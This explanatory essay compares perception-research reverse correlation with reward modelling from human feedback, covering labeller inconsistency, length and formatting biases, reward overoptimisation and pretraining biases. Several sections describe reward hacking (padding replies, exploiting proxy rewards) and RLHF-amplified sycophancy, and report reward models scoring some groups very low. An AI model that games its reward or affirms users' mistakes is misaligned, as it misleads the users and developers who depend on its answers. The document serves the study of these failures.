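Cherep and colleagues compared the chains with two more direct procedures. In one, the model rated single images from 1 to 10. In the other, it chose between two images that differed on one slider, and a Bradley-Terry model estimated a straight-line preference for that slider. Both procedures yielded weaker preferences than the chains. Their results differed more from those of the chains when the chains showed stronger links between sliders (correlation 0.63), as we would expect if a model prefers certain features only in combination. Studying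 each slider separately would miss such preferences.

The weaker preferences are less convincing evidence that direct questions missed something. Cherep and colleagues turned the ratings into weights, so a 10 counted only twice as much as a 5, however consistently the model would have chosen the image rated 10. A straight line also can't represent a preference for the middle of a slider, and a chain that gets stuck can look like a strong preference. Neither procedure asked a model in words whether it associates intelligence with glasses or ethnicity, so the comparison doesn't show that the models would have hidden these associations if asked.

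## Is feedback on AI outputs the same kind of measurement?

Cherep and colleagues point out that the Barker rule behind MCMCP is exactly the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to learn a reward model from labellers' choices. But developers also train an AI system to score as highly as possible on the reward model, which psychologists rarely do with a classification image.

### The shared equation

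In a two-image forced choice, a linear observer with logistic internal noise picks face A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−T·(n_A − n_B))

Now take a labeller who compares two replies to the same *prompt*, which is the user's request. Let f(A) be a list of reply A's features, such as its length and its number of errors, and suppose the reply's utility is a weighted sum of them, w·f(A). The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

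P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−w·(f(A) − f(B)))

This is the logistic observer from the three-pixel example, applied to the difference between two outputs. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes. If the reward is a weighted sum, this is ordinary logistic regression.

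| Role | Perception experiment | Feedback on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Stimulus | Output |
| What both options share | Base image | Prompt |
| How much each feature counts | Template | Reward function |
| Why the same pair can draw different answers | Internal noise | Labeller inconsistency |
| The researcher's estimate | Classification image | Fitted reward model |

Knox (2025) draws a second link between the fields in *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*. Every RLHF method assumes some rule by which people turn their desires into choices. Knox describes this rule as effectively a psychological model, which RLHF inverts to infer what people want. The parallel between reward models and classification images goes further than either link, and it is based only on the equations.

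Perception researchers also apply templates to features other than pixels. In *Forgetting in visual working memory*, the observer compares a remembered pattern with a new one, and the template weights the squared size of each change because the direction of the change doesn't matter. *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* models people's choices with a logistic regression on relative differences in three sound features. The regression also includes one weight for a general bias towards one response and another for inertia. Standard reward models have no such terms. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that labellers might systematically value the reply on the left more highly, but that developers usually assume they don't.

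Anything that adds the same amount to the utility of both replies cancels out, just as the base image does. Choices therefore reveal only differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. A score of 7 for a poem and 4 for a medical answer doesn't show that people value the poem more, because subtracting 5 from the score of every reply to the poetry prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged.

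The prompt can also change what makes a reply good, much as the base face determined whether an observer's image contained a smile or a frown. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, people want a summary to be more concise than creative writing. A single weight for conciseness would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two.

### Outputs have correlated features

In white noise, no pixel's value helps to predict another's, but features of AI outputs can be correlated because a trained model writes them. For example, the model's longer replies may also tend to be more accurate.

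Suppose that length and correctness each have a standard deviation of 1 across a model's replies and a correlation of 0.6. A labeller compares pairs of independent replies and cares only about correctness, so the true weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for length. If the features are roughly Gaussian and there are plenty of comparisons, different methods give these estimates:

| Method | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
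|---|---|---|
| Average of chosen minus rejected replies, rescaled | 1 | 0.6 |
| Regression on both features | 1 | 0 |
| Regression on length alone | – | about 0.5 |
| Regression on length and an imperfect measure of correctness | about 0.35 | about 0.33 |

Simple averaging gives length 0.6 times as much weight as correctness, because the labeller picks the more correct replies and these also tend to be longer. Regression on both features removes this error, as the inverse-covariance correction does for smooth noise. But regression can only correct for features that the model represents, so if the model has no measure of correctness, it will use length as a substitute.

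The last row is probably closer to real reward models, which can measure correctness to some extent. In that row, the measure of correctness includes an independent error that varies as much as correctness itself. Length then gets nearly as much weight as this measure, although the labeller still doesn't care about length.

Testing the reward model on similar replies would not clearly reveal the problem. In this example, the labeller's true utility predicts about 73% of choices and length alone predicts about 63%, a gap that a developer might blame on inconsistent labellers. The length-only model's accuracy would drop to 50% if length and correctness became unrelated, and to 37% if their correlation were −0.6.

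Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment of this kind with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written replies with quality scores. They defined a reward weighted one-quarter on truthfulness and three-quarters on instruction-following, used it to label pairs of replies, and trained reward models only on those labels. They varied the correlation between the two features in the training data, then tested each model on new replies where the correlation was either the same or negative.

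| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar replies hardly changed, while accuracy on unfamiliar replies fell steadily. The gap was already 4.8 points when the two features were uncorrelated in the training data, so correlation explains only part of it. But the gap grew to 8.1 points at a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that unlimited data would solve the problem here because there would always be some replies that break the pattern. If the two features always occurred together, more data of the same kind would not help.

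A correlation between reply length and score doesn't establish that a reward model has a length bias. In the example above, even a perfect reward model's scores would have a correlation of 0.6 with length, because the longer replies tend to be better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an attempted correction raised one reward model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a standard test set. Neither figure alone shows how much weight the model gives to length itself.

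Correcting a reward model for length can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections: balancing the lengths in the training data and separating length from quality inside the reward model. Both made rewards depend less on length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers wanted the longer reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation towards other features that happen to correlate with quality. In the example, if a developer removed the effect of length from a model that couldn't judge correctness, the model would come to rely on another substitute, such as a confident tone.

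Reverse correlation has a further safeguard: the experimenter randomly assigns the noise each person sees. Many preference datasets lack it because users write the prompts and then judge the replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and prefer them. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that anyone who asks such a question, including a worried patient, wants jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend randomly assigning prompts and replies to labellers and deliberately varying the features that usually occur together.

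### The pretrained network acts as a prior

In the letter S experiment, all 2,500 weights were estimated from the observers' responses. A reward model, by contrast, usually starts as a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and training on labellers' choices only adjusts it.

The network is non-linear, so it can represent preferences that a template cannot, such as a preferred length that depends on the prompt. It also needs far fewer choices than if it had to learn language from them. But what it learned beforehand can influence its scores, just as an image generator's training photographs influenced the faces in GSP.

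Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models more strongly favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Relationship words outnumbered achievement words for both groups, but the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 2.3 achievement words for the Llama-based models and none for the Gemma-based ones.

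An earlier comparison involved two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked versions of "Freedom" highest. The labellers can't be responsible for that difference. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

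These results contradict an assumption in RLHF identified by *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023): that a reward model contains only the preferences in the data collected to train it. They don't show that pretraining overrides clear evidence from labellers. Preference datasets mostly compare longer replies, so they may contain little evidence about the best one-word answer to such a question, in which case the network has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

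A psychologist who smooths a classification image also uses a prior, but can vary the amount of smoothing and see what changes. Developers could do something similar by training several reward models on the same choices, each starting from a different language model. Where the reward models disagree, the choices did not settle the answer. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the choices did settle it, because language models learn from much of the same text.

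### Optimising against the estimate

Suppose labellers prefer longer replies up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but they only compare replies of 50 to 250 words. A reward model could correctly learn that longer is better within this range. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward might then write 2,000-word replies, which are much longer than any the labellers compared or would like.

Even a correct correlation can stop holding. In the earlier example, picking the longest of 100 existing replies would raise length by about 2.5 standard deviations and correctness by about 1.5, so the length-only reward model would be fairly useful. But a chatbot that learned to add padding could raise length just as much without improving correctness. MCMCP also moves towards stimuli with high utility, but a person judges every step. In RLHF, the reward model scores most of the steps, so developers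 must show labellers the new outputs to discover such errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens. Human judgements were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a chatbot's replies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

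One method they used was *best-of-n*, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure optimisation, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different replies have moved from the original chatbot's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

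gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The reward rises at first, reaches a peak at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error of equal variance, half of any increase in the score would be real, so the gold reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or some other process is involved. The padding and the 2,000-word reply are possible examples of such a process.

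How far is it safe to optimise, given the number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified case in which the rewards of different replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula contains two limits. A small K allows only a mild preference for better replies. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so the data can't help choose among the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M.

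Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold reward a proxy achieves depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on the square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in that reward for each proxy. Curves based on M or its square root fitted much worse. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, and slightly better when their labels were noisy, so the evidence that growth is very slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

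In both studies, an AI model stood in for the person, so the results can't show how people would react to strange new outputs. Aouad and colleagues also selected among replies from an unchanged chatbot, whereas reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. They leave tests with human preferences and with reinforcement learning to future work.

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the chatbot directly on people's choices, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

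A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the same pattern in RLHF, in direct training on choices, and in selection among finished replies. It explains that optimisation changes outputs in ways the reward model can't detect. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight tendency towards longer replies in the preference data. An error that would be barely visible in a classification image can therefore become the most noticeable feature of a chatbot's replies.

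### Can choices separate values from the way people choose?

Even a perfect prediction of a person's every choice would not determine what the person values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which represents their values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

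A labeller who always picks the more correct reply may value correctness and choose well, value errors and always choose the opposite of what they want, or have no preferences and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so showing the labeller more pairs would not reveal which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two accounts, though most people would reject both as absurd. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. An account in which the person always does exactly what they want is simpler than a realistic one, which would have to describe each human bias in detail. Their proofs depend on a reasonable measure of simplicity, and their claim that any realistic account is complex is a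 conjecture that they support with informal arguments.

The reversal is also possible in the Bradley-Terry model. The chance of choosing A over B depends on γ(u_A − u_B), where γ represents how decisively someone chooses. Changing the sign of γ and of every utility leaves all the probabilities the same. Developers avoid this by assuming that γ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer.

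That assumption is easy to accept, but it doesn't settle more realistic cases. Suppose a labeller's choices show a weight of 0.5 on length. The labeller might value longer replies, or might be impressed by them without wanting them. If v is the weight in the labeller's values and b is the weight added by the bias, the choices reveal only v + b. Presenting the same pairs again would not separate the two, because a stable bias produces consistent answers. Perception researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a template reflects a concept or a strategy for the task. They can still report the template as a fact about behaviour, but a developer who wants the chatbot to serve people's values needs to know v.

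Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. For example, a developer might assume that the order of two replies should not affect which one is better, and so count any effect of order as bias. Or the developer might assume that choices made after checking the facts reflect people's values better than quick ones. If the weight on length fell from 0.5 to 0.1 after checking, the developer could then attribute the drop of 0.4 to bias.

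Such inferences are still worth making despite the theorem. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions. The theorem does mean that a developer has to supply these assumptions, because the data alone can't determine them.

Another approach is to teach labellers to choose in the way the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this with pairs of paths. Some participants learned to judge a path by the total reward it collected, and others by its *regret*, which is how far it fell short of the best available decisions. A path that heads straight for a prize without reaching it has collected no reward but also has no regret, so the same choice can imply different values under the two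 rules.

Participants practised on 12 pairs with feedback and then judged 50 more. Among those who learned the regret rule, how closely they followed it in the last six practice pairs did not predict how closely they followed it later (correlation −0.14, p = 0.71), though six pairs give only a very rough measure. Teaching labellers a rule could supply the missing assumption about how people choose, but a developer would still have to check that they follow it on real outputs, where nobody has an independent record of their values.

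### What did the labeller think the output was?

A labeller can have clear values, choose according to them, and still reward the wrong thing. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers approved because they believed it had grasped it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to argue that people give feedback on what they believe the system did.

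In one model of feedback, each output has two lists of features, one of what it actually contains and one of what the labeller believes it contains. The labeller's score is a weighted sum of the believed features. The developer wants to recover those weights and apply them to the actual features.

One of their examples is computer code. If a labeller never notices a security vulnerability, their feedback contains no information about how much they would mind one, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. But adding a single program in which the labeller does notice a vulnerability is enough to determine the weight that the reward function should give to vulnerabilities, provided the developer knows what the labeller noticed in each program.

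Suppose a labeller gives valid code 3 points and takes off 4 for a vulnerability. Two valid programs have the same vulnerability, but the labeller notices it only in the first, so the first scores −1 and the second scores 3. A developer who knows this can compare the scores and infer the 4-point penalty. An ordinary reward model treats the programs as equivalent and predicts their average score, 1, for both, so it learns a penalty of only 2 points.

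In general, Lang and Forré prove that the developer can recover the true scores if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted combination of the features that labellers believed they saw in the outputs they judged. Labellers can miss many flaws, but they must sometimes notice each kind. The proof assumes the labeller gives exact scores. Choices between two outputs reveal only differences in score, which is enough for the two programs but can leave more uncertainty in other cases.

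The hard part is knowing what labellers believed. Lang and Forré propose estimating this from the internal representations of a large AI model, for instance after prompting it to read the output as a typical human evaluator would. They call the idea preliminary, since a model might imitate people's answers without representing their beliefs internally. Asking labellers which problems they noticed would be a simpler but partial check.

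Such a check would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because Lang and Forré assume that, given their beliefs, people score outputs according to their values. But it would help separate mistakes about the output from other reasons for a choice, and beliefs about a program are much easier to test than values.

### A criterion and a value

Perception researchers tell observers which concept to use, such as trustworthiness or dominance. Labellers also follow instructions, and different instructions produce different rewards. HH-RLHF, a public dataset, contains one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. The two sets also have different prompts, and many in the harmlessness set are attempts to get a harmful reply.

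Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of this dataset with added synthetic labels, so that every pair had a judgement on both criteria. They trained reward models that were given the relevant criterion, but the training data paired each criterion only with its usual prompts. When they swapped the prompts between criteria, for example by asking for the more helpful reply to a harmful request, all three types of model were right less than 55% of the time. Accuracy improved when the training data included more of these unusual combinations. Choices made under one instruction are therefore a poor guide to how the same criterion applies to unfamiliar requests, unless labellers have judged some of those requests too.

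*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists another assumption behind RLHF, that choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values. A labeller who picks the more helpful reply shows what they count as helpful in that comparison, but not that they want helpfulness to outweigh honesty or safety, or even that they agree with the instruction. For example, someone can correctly pick the more persuasive of two advertisements while wishing that neither existed.

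Asking what people would endorse after reflection does not give developers a single, stable answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They also describe a study of choices between gambles in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. A developer who recorded both answers would still have to decide which one to train on.

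## How reliable and how biased are judgements of AI outputs?

Labellers often disagree about which of two AI outputs is better, and many change their own answer when shown the same pair again. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that the researchers who built the HH-RLHF dataset agreed with its labellers on 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Wu also showed pairs from the dataset to 50 new people, whose choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

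Agreement is similar on other tasks. In *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, a second round of human ratings matched the first on an average of 67.4% of comparisons, ranging from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian. People who chose between open-ended research proposals for *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

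Studies that show the same person the same pair twice are rarer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on stored personal details and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

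With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. The 68% may also be a little too low, because an answer of "about the same" the second time counted as a change of mind. Still, it is close to the 67% expected of an observer whose internal noise equals the external noise.

The limits derived earlier for repeated trials imply that even a perfect model of these people would predict between 68% and 80% of their choices overall, and between 74% and 85% on the "much better" pairs. The reward model in the same study predicted 72.8% of those choices for people it had not learned from, so it may have little room to improve.

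### Carelessness, close calls and real disagreement

Two randomly chosen labellers can agree about which of two replies is better 68% of the time either because nobody has a firm view or because everybody does but some disagree. If each labeller picks reply A with a probability of 0.8, the agreement rate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rate is the same if 80% of labellers always pick A and the other 20% always pick B.

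Showing the pair again tells the groups apart. People in the first group repeat their own choice 68% of the time, and people in the second always do. In general, if people's two answers are independent apart from their underlying preference,

self-agreement − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p

where p is a labeller's chance of picking A and the variance is across labellers. The gap is zero if everyone has the same chance of picking A.

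Estimating how much of the disagreement between labellers comes from individual inconsistency requires agreement rates both between and within labellers for the same pairs. *Aya Model* reports 67.4% agreement between labellers and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% within labellers, but the figures come from different people doing different tasks, so their similarity doesn't show that almost all disagreement is inconsistency. In the second study, each participant judged replies to their own questions, so there were no choices by other people to compare.

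Someone who often changes their answer when shown the same pair of replies again may be careless or may find the replies equally good. Including some pairs with an obvious answer helps distinguish the two, and so does asking how strong each preference is.

| Cause of disagreement | Pairs with an obvious answer | Same pair again, order reversed | Other labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Frequent errors | Answer often changes | Disagree at random |
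| Close call | Few errors | Answer often changes | Disagree at random |
| Different values | Few errors | Answer stays the same | Disagree consistently |
| Different reading of the question | Few errors | Answer stays the same | Disagree until the instructions are clearer |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines most of these checks, though its labellers rated how similar two replies were, not which was better. They gave identical replies the top score in 46 of 48 checks. When they rated pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. Different labellers' ratings of overall similarity correlated at only 0.467, with more agreement about similarity of form (0.688) than of meaning (0.445). The labellers were evidently attentive and fairly consistent, so much of the disagreement must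 come from differences in how they judged similarity.

Developers could add repeated pairs to ordinary data collection at little cost. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes duplicating some items and comparing each labeller's answers to the same item, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. In the paper's analysis, this method assesses labellers more accurately than comparing their answers with an expert's, especially on datasets where choices are close to evenly split.

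Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried to work out the causes from PRISM, an existing dataset in which people talk to language models, often about contentious topics, and score the replies. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items in which the same person had scored both items. In about 20% of the pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then looked at 44 of these inconsistently scored pairs in which both items had exactly the same prompt and reply.

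They classified 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no real view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One labeller gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Four more cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

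These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency. Scores alone also can't show what the labeller was thinking, and the categories depend partly on the topic. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude, while an unstable score for a controversial answer usually counts as a constructed preference.

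In their second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points higher than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything 100 is bound to be consistent, so part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from how they measured consistency. A developer who filters labellers on this score could discard moderate labellers along with careless ones.

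### Do people notice when their choice has been swapped?

Wu's 50 participants each chose the better reply in 20 pairs. After ten of these choices, they had to explain their decision while looking only at the reply they had supposedly chosen. In four of the ten cases, the program displayed the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. This resembles earlier experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of swaps.

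Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the rejected reply. One participant preferred a reply explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The program then displayed the rejected reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people missed. Nine participants who hadn't objected during the experiment described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, and some explanations matched the original choice even though the participant hadn't objected. The experiment also did not test whether choices are stable, since a person could miss a swap and still pick the same reply if shown the pair again. But the result does undermine the use of written explanations as a check on choices, because people can readily explain choices they never made.

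Reward models don't help much in catching bad labels either. Wu trained two of them on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average difference between its scores for good and bad replies halved once 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, this took 33%. Errors of this size do occur. Correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed which reply the ratings favoured in nearly half of all examples, and the bug had gone unnoticed for months.

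Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping them on the 30% with the clearest difference. That is worrying, because labellers make most mistakes on close pairs. But the test was harsher than real labelling because it swapped every label in the group, while an undecided labeller would get about half of the close pairs wrong.

### Recovering the features behind people's choices

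A classification image shows which parts of a picture influenced an observer. The nearest equivalent for text comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for any given pair.
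3. Have a language model name each feature from examples, and keep only the names that correctly describe the feature in new pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the choice, allowing for the difference in word count.

The first three steps show how the replies differ, without using people's choices. Those differences limit what the dataset could reveal, much as the noise limits what can appear in a classification image. The fourth step estimates the weights.

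What people appear to value depends on how the replies they compare differ. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, were asked to start conversations about their values. The PRISM replies came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, so those replies differed more in content. Researchers who analysed only PRISM could conclude that people care mostly about tone simply because the replies differed in little else.

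Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predicted choices in seven datasets. The features' average AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking) was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. Some labellers in Community Alignment had written explanations, and 60% of these matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

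Weights estimated from real replies are less trustworthy than those estimated from random noise, because features of real replies occur together. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so a general dislike of environmentalism seems unlikely. Movva and colleagues read the examples, and the problem seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. Researchers could test this by adding the same sentence about sustainability to replies to relevant and irrelevant questions.

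### Length, formatting and confidence

Labellers tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted replies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three sources of preference data using a strength score, which is positive if people favour a trait and negative if they avoid it. One source is arena data, which comes from a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots.

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena data | PRISM |
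|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The preference for verbosity is the strongest of these preferences in MultiPref and PRISM, and is nearly as strong as the one for formatting in the arena data. Longer replies may contain better information, so the scores don't show how much of the preference is a mistake.

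The preference for formatting remains after controlling for length. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points in the arena data. In the Community Alignment data, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 percentage points. This is a very large effect for a change that leaves the information the same, although lists may also make a reply easier to use.

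A confident tone helps in some settings and hurts in others. In HH-RLHF, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and on Reddit unqualified answers gained 8. In PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, replies that asserted a definite opinion lost 8 points and those that refused to give any opinion lost 14. PRISM's labellers apparently wanted the chatbot to engage with the topic without taking sides. A reward model that learned from HH-RLHF to penalise hedging would misjudge what they wanted.

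The datasets differ on other features too. Flippant jokes help a reply on Reddit and in the arena data but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena visitors strongly dislike refusals. Replies that refused lost 31 points, often because the competing reply complied with a toxic request. In HH-RLHF, replies that complied with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Some of these differences come from the people judging and some from their instructions, since many HH-RLHF labellers had to judge which reply was more harmful.

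### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to affirm what users believe even when a more truthful answer would contradict them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that several commercial assistants did this and looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. They labelled the replies with features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how each feature affected the choices. People were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views, so the researchers concluded that human feedback contributes to sycophancy.

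Later work suggests the effect is smaller and more dependent on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that found preferred replies only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets. The paper's own analysis covers arena data, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and takes into account whether the user was right. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs did not differ. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, and preferring agreement with a correct claim is not a bias.

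Training on even a small preference for agreement can make a model much more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's replies to mistaken users endorse the mistake, and that these replies score 0.5 higher on average than the rest, with the same spread. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of endorsing the mistake therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.5β), which raises the share of such replies from 20% to 40% at β = 2 and to 65% at β = 4.

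A utility difference of 0.5 corresponds to winning only 62% of comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer who looked at a few dozen choices could easily miss it. By the same calculation, stronger optimisation makes the chatbot less sycophantic if truthful replies score higher on average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on how agreement and reward correlate in the original chatbot's replies, so the labels alone don't determine the outcome.

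### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers can't show a person every possible stimulus, but they can have a reward model score every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the one-word test described earlier, in which a reward model scores every item in its vocabulary as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. They ran it on ten leading models, with about 128,000 possible answers for those built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

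Reward models with similar training gave very different answers. One ranked the rare word "sonder" (the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own) near the top. It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, while another model by the same developer gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. A reward model has no internal noise in this test, so chance variation in its responses can't explain these differences.

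Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors have made 1.8 million choices between Wikipedia topics. On average, two reward models agreed on the order of a pair of topics about 78% of the time, but a reward model and the public ranking agreed only about 65% of the time. "Unconditional love" came first for five models and "Sports bra" for another. The public ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th.

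A more disturbing gap was over the topic "Black people", which the public ranked around 200th out of about 7,500 topics and the models ranked around 6,600th on average. In the one-word test, some models' lowest-scoring answers also included words for gay people and for some ethnic groups. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and their question, "Which do you rank higher?", differed slightly from the one the models received, but neither problem plausibly explains a gap of more than 6,000 places.

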